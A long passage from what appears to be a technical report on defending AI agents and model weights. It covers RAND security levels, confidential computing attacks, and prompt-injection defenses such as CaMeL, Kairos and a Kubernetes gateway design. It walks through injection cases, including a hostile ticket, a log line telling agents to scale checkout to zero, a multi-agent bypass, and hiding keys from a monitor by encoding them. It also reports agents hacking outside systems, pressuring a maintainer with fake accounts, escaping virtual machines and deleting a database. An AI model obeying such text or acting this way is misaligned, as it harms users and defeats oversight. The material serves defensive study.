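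Other developers have had similar problems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic partially halted training in September. In August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In a July test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access switched on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

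### RAND's levels for protecting weights

An agent that gains administrator access to its developer's cluster may be able to copy model weights, including its own. Most work on protecting weights, however, began as a defense against human thieves. Training a leading model is expensive, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and remove its safeguards. They can also keep using it, because the developer cannot revoke a stolen copy as it would a stolen credential.

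Much of the current debate goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into data centers, and proposes five security levels. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
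|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

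The levels let a developer and a critic discuss security against the same attacker instead of arguing over whether it is "strong". They are still estimates, because nobody can safely test a company's defenses with a billion-dollar operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. Among other measures, it recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, limiting the bandwidth out of the systems that hold them, and using confidential computing.

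### What companies and governments commit to

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with serious cyberattacks and SL4 for those that could fully automate AI research. The recommendations cover the whole industry, including Google, because one company's precautions achieve less if a competitor's equally capable model is easy to steal.

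Anthropic activated its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop most criminal groups from stealing model weights, but Anthropic did not claim that it would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. At the time, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause if it could not meet a required standard. The version adopted in February 2026 no longer commits it to pause unilaterally, so its security targets are now less binding.

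OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, even if OpenAI never releases it. OpenAI began applying its strictest security rules to its Astra models in August 2026, when it concluded that they might have reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets European and Californian rules.

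California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft or alteration by insiders or outsiders. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice specify which kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop. Neither law sets a RAND level as a minimum. A company can therefore comply with California's rule by accurately describing defenses that a foreign intelligence service could defeat.

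OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls on governments to require developers, companies that run models for others, and customers to secure the systems they control. Including the companies that run models is sensible, because a copy stolen from a rented server is as useful to a thief as one stolen from the developer.

### Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth

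When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it announced that it was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A model's weights can fill many hard drives, while its answers are mostly short text, so a limit can leave room for the answers and still make copying the weights slow.

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second. Copying the weights would take about 11.6 days, but the same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens of answers every second, at roughly four bytes per token. These numbers are only illustrative, since Anthropic did not publish its limit. The limit works best with monitoring, because the delay only helps if somebody notices the theft before it is complete.

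A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Developers commonly store each number with less precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, and a thief might accept a greater loss of quality than a customer would. If compression reduced the file to a quarter of its size, the theft would take 2.9 days, short enough to finish over a holiday weekend. The limit also has to cover the combined traffic through all exits, because ten connections each limited to one megabyte per second could carry the uncompressed file in 28 hours.

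A thief who used only 1% of the permitted bandwidth would attract less attention but would need more than three years to steal the full terabyte, or about 289 days with the same compression. By then, the developer might have found the intruder or replaced the model, though an old model can still be dangerous if it can help someone build a weapon. The thief might also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary. To detect this, Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers recompute a sample of answers and check whether they match what the server sent.

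Insiders are harder to stop. An engineer who can change the limit can remove it, and a technician who can take a drive out of the building can bypass the network. Developers also have to exempt the fast connections they use to move weights between data centers. Anthropic requires a second person to authorize access to the weights, which helps against one dishonest employee but less against two working together or an intruder who controls both accounts.

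### What confidential computing adds

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit over networks. But an ordinary server has to decrypt data to compute with it, and then anyone who controls the machine can read it from memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that remove much of this risk. The processor sets up a protected area, encrypts that area's memory with keys that stay inside the chip, and prevents the machine's operating system from reading it. Recent NVIDIA GPUs offer similar protection for the work they run.

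The hardware can also prove what code is running, through a process called attestation. When the protected area starts, the processor computes a hash of the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. The developer keeps the weights encrypted, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hash matches approved software. If an intruder has changed the inference server, the hash will differ and the weights will stay encrypted. Customers can use the same check before sending private prompts.

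This would be a strong defense against a dishonest cloud administrator, or against an intruder who reaches the host machine through a shared-server flaw like the one Wiz found in NVIDIA's toolkit. It would not make the approved software safe. If the inference server has a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the protected area, the attacker can read the decrypted weights there. If someone tampers with the software before the developer approves it, attestation will correctly confirm that the tampered version is running, much as LiteLLM's signature was valid on a malicious release.

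The protection is also weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing in recent Intel and AMD server processors. With equipment costing under $1,000, they observed the traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered secret keys, including ones that sign Intel's attestations. They could then forge proof that a machine was protected, and they showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's GPU protection. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had recently attacked an older type of memory with a device that cost about $50. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

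Few criminals can get into a guarded data center, but a state might recruit a technician or intercept equipment before delivery. A false attestation could also come from a machine in the attacker's own laboratory, since a valid signature does not show where the chip is. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to individual processors that it has registered in its own data centers. It must still guard those machines, because a thief who extracts a registered processor's signing keys could pass the check.

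## CaMeL and Kairos: keeping untrusted text from directing actions

Encrypted memory and hardened sandboxes do not help when an agent follows a stranger's instructions using access it is supposed to have. Several research teams therefore assume that hostile text will sometimes deceive the model, and have designed systems that limit what it can do when that happens. The simplest proposal is to choose carefully which abilities an agent has at the same time, which requires no new software.

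### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the three together to steal the private data, but the theft fails if any one is missing. Willison pointed to the same combination in discussing EchoLeak. He was especially worried about people who connect tools themselves over MCP, because a vendor can close a leak in its own product but cannot control which tools customers combine. Even a single tool can supply all three. GitHub's MCP server could read issues that anyone can write, open private repositories, and propose code changes that revealed what it had read.

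Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of three properties: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. Microsoft's advice for workflows also covers these properties. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

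The main difference is that Meta's test includes the phrase "change state". An agent that reads strangers' tickets and can delete customer records, but cannot send anything out, passes Willison's test because it cannot steal data. It fails Meta's test because deleting records changes state. Willison (2025) welcomed the change for this reason in *New prompt injection papers*.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant may read the web and know a customer's private details if it asks before booking or paying. A research agent may send requests anywhere on the web if its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. An internal coding agent may change production systems if it reads only material from trusted authors. An agent can also change pairs during a session. For example, it can browse first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

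### Harm with only two properties

Willison soon objected on Hacker News (simonw, 2025) that Meta's diagram of the rule labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe". An agent without access to private data can still post abuse in a company's name, close every open bug report or, as Cline's could have, pass altered files to a more privileged job.

The other pairs can cause harm too. If an assistant reads strangers' emails and private files but cannot act, a hostile email can still make it give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the employee may pay the wrong person. An agent that reads only trusted text can delete a database by mistake, as PocketOS's agent did. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or misinformation in their answers, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

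Applying the rule also depends on what counts as a session. Meta considers a session new if it has a fresh context window, so the model starts without the earlier text. But if the agent has long-term memory, a stranger's instructions can return in the next session, as they did in Zenity's attack on AgentCore.

The rule is still worth using because an engineer can check it from a list of an agent's tools, without measuring how easily the model is deceived. But many useful agents need all three properties. A help-desk agent, for example, has to read strangers' tickets, look up their accounts and reply. Meta would have a person approve the replies, which removes much of the benefit of automation. CaMeL is an attempt to let such an agent do more on its own.

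### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind and collaborators, introduced CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that CaMeL builds on a design with two language models that he proposed in 2023.

One model, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but does not receive the tools' output. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that specifies which tools to call and how to use their results. The other model, the reader, processes untrusted text and returns a value in a specified form, such as a summary or an email address. The reader has no tools, so in a Kubernetes cluster it could run in its own container without credentials.

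In Willison's 2023 design, a hostile document could make the reader return an attacker's email address, and the planner's program would then send a file there. CaMeL closes this gap with an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. These records are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. A new value computed from an old one inherits the old one's record.

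Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a small function that receives the tool's name, the call's arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call. A policy can refuse to email an address because it came from a stranger's document, even if the document looks harmless, so it does not have to recognize an attack.

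### A ticket and an emailed summary

Suppose an engineer at the dentists' booking company gives an agent the email address of Nadia, who is on call, and asks it to send her a summary of the newest ticket. The planner writes a program that fetches the ticket, has the reader summarize it, and emails the summary to that address. The interpreter marks the ticket and the summary as untrusted. The company's policy allows untrusted text in the body of an email, since otherwise nobody could send a summary, but it requires the recipient's address to be trusted. Nadia's address came from the engineer, so the interpreter sends the email.

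Now suppose the ticket is hostile. It contains instructions to send the customer list to an outside address and to say in the summary that the booking page is working again. The planner never receives this text, so the program has no step that opens the customer list, and the recipient is already fixed. CaMeL keeps the ticket from changing the action or the recipient, but it doesn't ensure that what the reader writes is true. The reader may still follow the second instruction, and Nadia may then ignore a real outage because of the false summary.

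The protection is weaker if the engineer asks the agent to email the summary to the contact person named in the ticket. The program must use the reader to find the address. The interpreter marks that address as untrusted, and the policy blocks the email or requires the engineer's approval. Willison and the CaMeL paper both warn that people who face too many approval requests stop checking them. The company could instead approve every address on its customer list, but an attacker could then write a ticket that gets the summary sent to the wrong customer.

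CaMeL is of little use when a user asks an agent to carry out whatever task a ticket contains, because the planner would have to write the program without knowing the task. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such requests "action-open" and found that undefended agents were most vulnerable to injection on them. Attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 43.3% when the request specified everything.

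### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated office software, Slack, banking and travel booking tools to complete 97 ordinary tasks. For the attacks, the benchmark pairs a task with an attacker's goal and hides instructions for that goal in material the agent has to read. The current version has 949 pairs, but some studies use a set of 629. Testers record how often the attacker achieves the goal, and how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack.

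AgentDojo's lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on CaMeL, so tests by other teams are especially useful. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested several defenses on the set of 629, all with GPT-4.1. They developed Kairos, the last defense in the table.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
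| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls with a model-written policy | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as without a defense. Other tests had similar results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and the agent completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 without it, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%.

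CaMeL also uses more tokens than an ordinary agent. The CaMeL paper reports about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, according to Hempel and colleagues. In Xu and colleagues' test, CaMeL used 3.3 times as many tokens in total, partly because small models often wrote programs that did not run and had to try again. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of attempts.

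Some of the tasks were lost because of how researchers run these tests. In Hempel and colleagues' experiments, nobody was available to approve blocked actions, so every request for approval counted against the defense. A company with staff to answer these requests would complete more tasks. The rest were lost because CaMeL plans in advance. An ordinary agent can read a search result before deciding what to do, while CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle the result without seeing it.

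Better models reduce that loss. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) switched off CaMeL's policies to measure how much planning alone lowers success on professional tasks shared among agents. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Even the smaller drop is large for a company that wants to automate routine work.

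### Repairs and successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL when several agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent requested information about job applicants from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. An instruction planted in the database did not reach the first two agents' planners, but the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' data to an outsider as well as to the intended colleague.

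The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter keeps tool output out of the instruction channel. In the paper's multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attack success averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The repair caused few additional task failures. A company that connects two protected agents by passing ordinary text between them could easily lose the protection without noticing.

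CapLite, from Xu and colleagues, is a simpler design for small models. Before the agent reads any outside text, its planner chooses every action that changes something. Ordinary code then allows each action only if the user's request states its recipient, amount or other target exactly. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. It completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, slightly more than CaMeL's 27.2% but well below the undefended agent's 50.2%. CapLite asks the user when the recipient appears only in a document, and these cases accounted for 8–12% of its failures. Most of its other failures came from poor planning by the small models.

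The same study tested defenses in which the agent's own model decides what to permit. When models wrote the policies for Progent, attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. Strict enforcement helps little if the model being guarded writes bad rules. CapLite avoids this problem by deriving its rules from the tool descriptions.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the planner's program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer without approval from the incident response team. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planner, which tries again. CaMeL would detect the violation only when it reached that step, possibly after a long investigation. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the search manageable, so it may reject some safe programs.

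These systems can still leak information. Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that there is no proof that CaMeL's tracking is sound, and that it can miss what a program reveals by not taking a branch. For example, if a program emails only customers who owe money, a customer who gets no email can infer that the records show no debt. *SoK* (2026), a survey, adds that individually permitted steps may be harmful in combination, and that CaMeL depends on a trusted request and correct policies.

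*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its display. The defended agent uses 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. Fake cookie notices and altered pixels could still mislead the model that reads the screen.

### Kairos: holding back an action until its purpose is clearer

CaMeL replaces the way an agent works, so a company cannot simply add it to a closed-source coding agent. Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos to leave the agent unchanged. The agent runs in a microVM, the kind of small virtual machine AgentCore uses, and its file changes and network traffic must pass through a monitor outside the microVM. The monitor treats a change the same way whether it came from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote, so the agent cannot avoid the checks by writing its own program.

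The company writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. Kairos's monitor allows an effect if its important details, such as the address of a request, came from a trusted source and the policy lets its data go to its destination. It refuses any effect the policy explicitly forbids. It holds all others for a second language model or a person to decide, but neither can override a refusal.

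Holding a change is useful because an attack's first step can look harmless. In one example, an agent setting up a code repository follows an outsider's guide, which tells it to add a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects have such scripts. Kairos makes the change in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent later saves a version, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The monitor blocks the request, which gives the second model enough evidence to discard the script.

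Kairos can also delay a request to an outside service if the agent doesn't need the answer immediately, and give the agent a placeholder in the meantime. It has to decide on a request for a web page at once, because the agent needs the page to continue. Holding actions also guards against mistakes. Kairos could have held a deletion request like PocketOS's while someone compared it with the task, as long as the policy had not already approved it.

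On AgentDojo, Kairos let through more attacks than CaMeL but completed more than twice as many ordinary tasks. Much of this advantage in task completion came from the second model. When Hempel and colleagues removed it and refused every effect the policy could not approve, Kairos's completion rate without attacks fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. The second model increased token use by 17.7% on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack.

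On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to discover what to do next, Kairos also reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. However, tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on something the monitor was holding.

These results provide little evidence of how well the boundary works in a real virtual machine. The benchmarks' tools are simulated, so the researchers connected Kairos to the simulated tool calls, which give the monitor the name of each tool and the purpose of each argument. In a real deployment, the monitor receives only files and network requests, so it may have to refer more decisions to the second model. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

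### Values the agent has changed

CaMeL's interpreter can track an address from a ticket to an email because it runs every step in between. Kairos has access only to what enters and leaves the agent, so it compares the two. Its current version treats values as matching if they are identical apart from capitalization and spacing.

Legitimate actions can fail this test. If a user gives a date as "July 4" and the agent writes "2026-07-04", Kairos may not match it to the user's date and may hold the action unnecessarily. Missing a harmful action is more serious. If a hijacked agent encodes a private key before sending it, Kairos may not recognize the key as sensitive. GitHub's scanner missed credentials from Copilot for the same reason. Kairos could also mistake an attacker's value for a trusted one if the two are identical.

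Hempel and colleagues admit this limit, and their claims about what the monitor will approve don't cover agents that deliberately disguise data. They claim only that such an agent's effects must still pass through the monitor. Kairos could instead treat everything the agent produces after reading untrusted text as untrusted, but it would then hold almost every action. A company that wants to protect a few very sensitive files would do better to keep them off the agent's machine.

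The second model can also be deceived, because it has to read some untrusted text to judge an action. In an adaptive test using AutoDojo, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% without a defense. The successful attacks occurred in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the second model mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

### Why filters do better in fixed tests

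Injection detectors are much easier to install than CaMeL or Kairos, and many have excellent published results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested whether such results hold when attackers adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output). Most of the defenses had published attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

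Like Gray Swan's Shade, the automated attacks revised their messages based on the system's responses. They got past three of the four detectors over 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many successful messages resembled ordinary business text, as the EchoLeak email did, so a stricter detector would also have blocked legitimate messages. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated every defense they attacked.

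Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks more help than most real attackers would have, including the detectors' confidence scores. AutoDojo is more realistic in this respect, because its attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded and gets six rounds to improve. Even so, its success rate against a detector called PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, though it reached only 4.6% on the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash.

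None of the 12 defenses separated planning from reading, and five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL. In a more independent comparison, Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defenses overall, though it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. Rewording an attack does not help against CaMeL if its policies are correct, because the interpreter checks where a value came from, not how the surrounding text is worded.

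### The case for training models to resist

Training a model to ignore injected instructions builds the protection into the model, so customers do not have to write policies and the agent can still change its plan as it learns more. The best recent models also do well without CaMeL. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent test, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. CaMeL could not have prevented any more attacks on GPT-5.5 in that test, but it would still have made the agent fail some tasks.

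Greater ability does not produce this resistance by itself. In Xu and colleagues' tests of the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 model families, larger models followed injected instructions more often. The newest commercial models' low rates are therefore probably due at least partly to their developers' safety training. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in the multi-agent test, so it may have detected that the benchmark was a security test.

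The main weakness of the case is that most of the evidence comes from known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, and raised attack success from 2% to 96%. Commercial developers may train against stronger and more varied attacks, but Opus 5's results with Gray Swan's improved attacker show that a good score can still fall sharply. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result of zero as proof of general immunity, since large adaptive tests have found successful attacks on every leading model they covered.

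A well-trained model may be enough for an agent that only drafts text for a person to check, and CaMeL's lost tasks would be hard to justify there. If an agent can pay strangers or delete records, even a small failure rate gives an attacker a reason to keep trying, so fixed rules about recipients and actions are worth some lost tasks. Training is still useful in that case because CaMeL does not protect what the reader writes. A reader that ignores instructions in a hostile ticket is less likely to tell Nadia that a broken booking page is working.

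## A Kubernetes design that assumes the agent is compromised

CaMeL and better training both aim to stop hostile text from directing an agent. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters assumes that those defenses have already failed. It starts from the premise that "the model is not a security boundary", so every safeguard has to work even when an attacker chooses each tool the agent calls and every detail of the call. Careful instructions and injection filters may reduce how often an attacker gains that control, but the design does not depend on them.

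The design also covers tool servers that turn malicious, employees who use an agent to exceed their own permissions, and mistakes that involve no attacker. It assumes that the cluster's control plane and the programs that enforce its rules are secure. An intruder who controls those, as an intruder controlled LiteLLM's release pipeline in October, can defeat the design.

### What the agent can reach

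The design has seven layers, which cover the agent's identity, its permissions, the code it runs, its network traffic, its tool calls, the secrets it can access, and monitoring in case another layer fails.

Each agent and each kind of tool server (the program that carries out tool calls) has its own account in the cluster. These accounts use short-lived credentials instead of stored keys. By default they have read-only access to certain namespaces, the sections into which administrators divide a cluster. No agent may read stored secrets, open a shell in another program's container or change permissions, because each is a quick way to gain more access. AgentCore's old default roles gave agents much wider access.

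Scripts that the agent writes run in a sandbox with no credentials and normally no network access. The agent itself can contact the model provider, the gateway through which it uses tools, and the cluster's DNS service. It cannot contact the rest of the internet or the Kubernetes API server, which receives all requests to change the cluster. An agent confined like this could not have deleted PocketOS's database, even with the token it found, because its request would not have reached Railway.

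However, the sample network rule lets the agent look up any name through DNS, and Unit 42 found that code in AgentCore's sandbox could send data out that way. A company that copies the rule should also restrict which names the agent can look up.

Tool servers hold the passwords and keys that tools need and never include them in results, so the agent cannot leak them even if an attacker controls it completely. Tools that fetch logs remove keys and personal data from the logs before the model reads them. The agent's long-term memory records where each entry came from, and text from untrusted tool results needs a review before it is added. Administrators can restore an earlier copy of the memory, which would help against entries like those Zenity planted in AgentCore agents.

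Monitoring software in the operating system's kernel can kill a program that tries to open a credential file inside a sandbox. Other monitoring tools compare each account's requests with its usual behavior, and a burst of refused requests is a strong sign of an injection attempt. Staff can then follow a rehearsed procedure to revoke the agent's credentials, stop its containers and cut its network access.

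### The agent gateway

An agent gateway sits between agents and their tools, much as a model gateway such as LiteLLM sits between programs and models. In this design, every tool call passes through the agent gateway, which checks which agent is calling and for which user. It then sends the tool's name and arguments to a policy engine, a program that applies written rules. The engine has to check the arguments because the same tool can add three copies of a service or remove all of them.

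The paper's sample policy lets an agent read within its own namespaces and propose changes to approved code repositories. It requires human approval for restarts and scaling in production, and it blocks every request to scale a service to zero.

The gateway also stores a hash of each tool's description when the company approves the tool, and blocks the tool if the description later changes. This stops a supplier from getting a harmless tool approved and then adding hidden instructions to its description. The gateway can also strip suspicious formatting from a tool's results, but Podala Narasimha regards that as basic hygiene, not a security boundary.

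*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar gateway a year earlier, with a new, narrowly limited credential for each outside action. Its design relies more on language models. One agent reviews other agents' plans before they act, and a model translates regulations and company rules into policy code. The same hostile text can mislead both the reviewing agent and the agent it reviews, and a mistranslated rule could allow a harmful action every time an agent attempts it. Rules that engineers write and test themselves are safer for a production cluster.

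### A log line that asks for checkout to be shut down

The paper works through an attack on a company whose cluster runs a checkout service. The attacker controls another program in the same namespace, so they can write to that program's log but cannot stop checkout. In the log, they ask any agent that reads it to free up capacity by scaling checkout to zero. An agent with broad permissions might comply, which would leave customers unable to pay.

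In this design, a separate reader agent examines the logs with read-only tools, so it cannot scale anything. It sends a summary, marked as quoted data, to the planner, the agent that proposes changes. The attacker's request may survive in that summary, which this planner reads, whereas CaMeL's planner never receives such text. The attack stops at this stage if either the reader or the planner ignores the request, but neither is certain to.

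If the planner proposes scaling checkout to zero, the gateway refuses because the requested replica count is zero. No model takes part in that decision, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording the log line.

Suppose an engineer has misconfigured the gateway, or the attacker has stolen the agent's credential and can send requests directly to the API server. The API server first checks whether the account may scale services. It then applies admission control, which inspects the content of a change before the cluster accepts it. The sample admission rule rejects any request from an agent's account that would leave a service with no copies, even if the request bypassed the gateway.

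By the paper's own premise, this example has only two independent points of enforcement, not the three the paper counts. The third, the separation between reader and planner, still depends on how a model treats the summary.

The company also has to extend the sample admission rule to cover the tool server's account. As written, the rule applies only to accounts in the agents' namespace, but in the full design the tool server sends the request from its own account in another namespace. The paper mentions this requirement in its list of components, so an engineer who copied only the sample could miss it.

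### Requiring both the user's and the agent's permission

An agent may have more permissions than the person it works for. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, gives the example of an agent that installs updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The employee is not allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them.

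Delegated identity prevents this by allowing an action only if both the employee and the agent have permission for it. The gateway exchanges the employee's login token for a more limited one that names both the employee and the agent. OAuth, the standard that Drift used to connect to Salesforce, has an extension for this exchange. The tool server then compares the two sets of permissions. If an engineer may read logs, restart services and delete databases, and the agent may read logs, restart services and scale them, the agent can only read logs and restart services for that engineer.

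For requests to Kubernetes itself, the paper suggests impersonation, in which software with special permission makes a request in the user's name. Kubernetes then checks the user's permissions and records both identities. But it does not check whether the agent should be allowed to make the request, so the gateway has to. The sample admission rule would not catch such a request either, because it matches agents' account names and the request would carry the user's.

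Delegation also does little to protect against the hostile log line if the engineer who asked for help is allowed to scale checkout, because the agent could use the engineer's permissions to take an action the engineer never wanted.

The US standards agency NIST supports the same approach. Its August 2026 post *Back to the Future* argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. People often share their own passwords with agents instead, which makes it hard to tell later which of them took an action. NIST also recommends limiting each token to one service and using methods that make a stolen token useless without a separate key.

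Existing software can combine the two identities. *Agentic Security & Identity* (Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety, 2026) demonstrates a design on a cluster with two users, two agents, a tool, a model and an outside service. Longer chains are harder because there is no settled standard for carrying the original user's identity along when one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third. NIST lists several proposals.

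### When a person has to approve

The design grades human approval by the kind of action and by where it happens.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
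| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

Proposals are useful because many teams keep their cluster's intended settings in a code repository, and a program applies each change the team accepts. An agent can submit a change there instead of changing the cluster directly. A team member reviews it, and the team can reverse it later.

When an action needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the result. The approval covers only that call and soon expires, so an attacker cannot use approval for a restart to authorize something else.

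The design also limits how often an agent can act. An agent might keep restarting a service whose real problem is a slow database. Each restart is permitted but makes the outage worse. After a few failed attempts, a circuit breaker stops the agent and alerts a person. Podala Narasimha considers loops like this the most likely harm in practice, because they require no attacker.

NIST compares the habit of approving requests unread to an attack in which criminals send repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve". To reduce the number of requests, it mentions "flight plans" as one option, in which a person approves a set of planned actions in advance. The Kubernetes design reduces the number by letting agents read and propose changes without asking. The paper suggests counting and timing the approvals in each incident but has no results yet, so a company would have to find out for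 itself whether its engineers can keep up.

### Ordinary containers, gVisor and Kata

An ordinary container is the weakest of several ways to sandbox an agent's scripts, because the scripts share the machine's kernel. gVisor puts a program between the scripts and the kernel that itself handles the scripts' system calls. This gives the scripts far fewer ways to attack the kernel, but it slows programs that make many system calls.

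Kata Containers runs each pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together) in a separate small virtual machine with its own kernel, as AgentCore does with each agent.

The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project manages sandboxes and relies on gVisor or Kata to isolate them. It lets a company request a sandbox for one session, with a stable identity and its own storage, and can keep some ready so the agent does not wait for one to start. Podala Narasimha recommends deleting each sandbox after its session, because a sandbox that several users share could carry hostile files from one user to the next. His sample also gives the sandbox a read-only system disk, no administrative rights, one processor and one gibibyte of memory.

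The paper does not compare how well gVisor and Kata resist attack, and its source for gVisor's overhead is a 2019 study. Recent evidence on virtual machines is mixed. BeyondTrust's researcher ran his own commands inside AgentCore's microVM without escaping, but he was looking for credentials rather than trying to escape. OpenAI's strongest models have escaped from hardened virtual machines in the company's tests. Both gVisor and Kata are still much safer than an ordinary container for running code an attacker may have influenced, but a company should also keep credentials and network access out of the sandbox in case the isolation fails.

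### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

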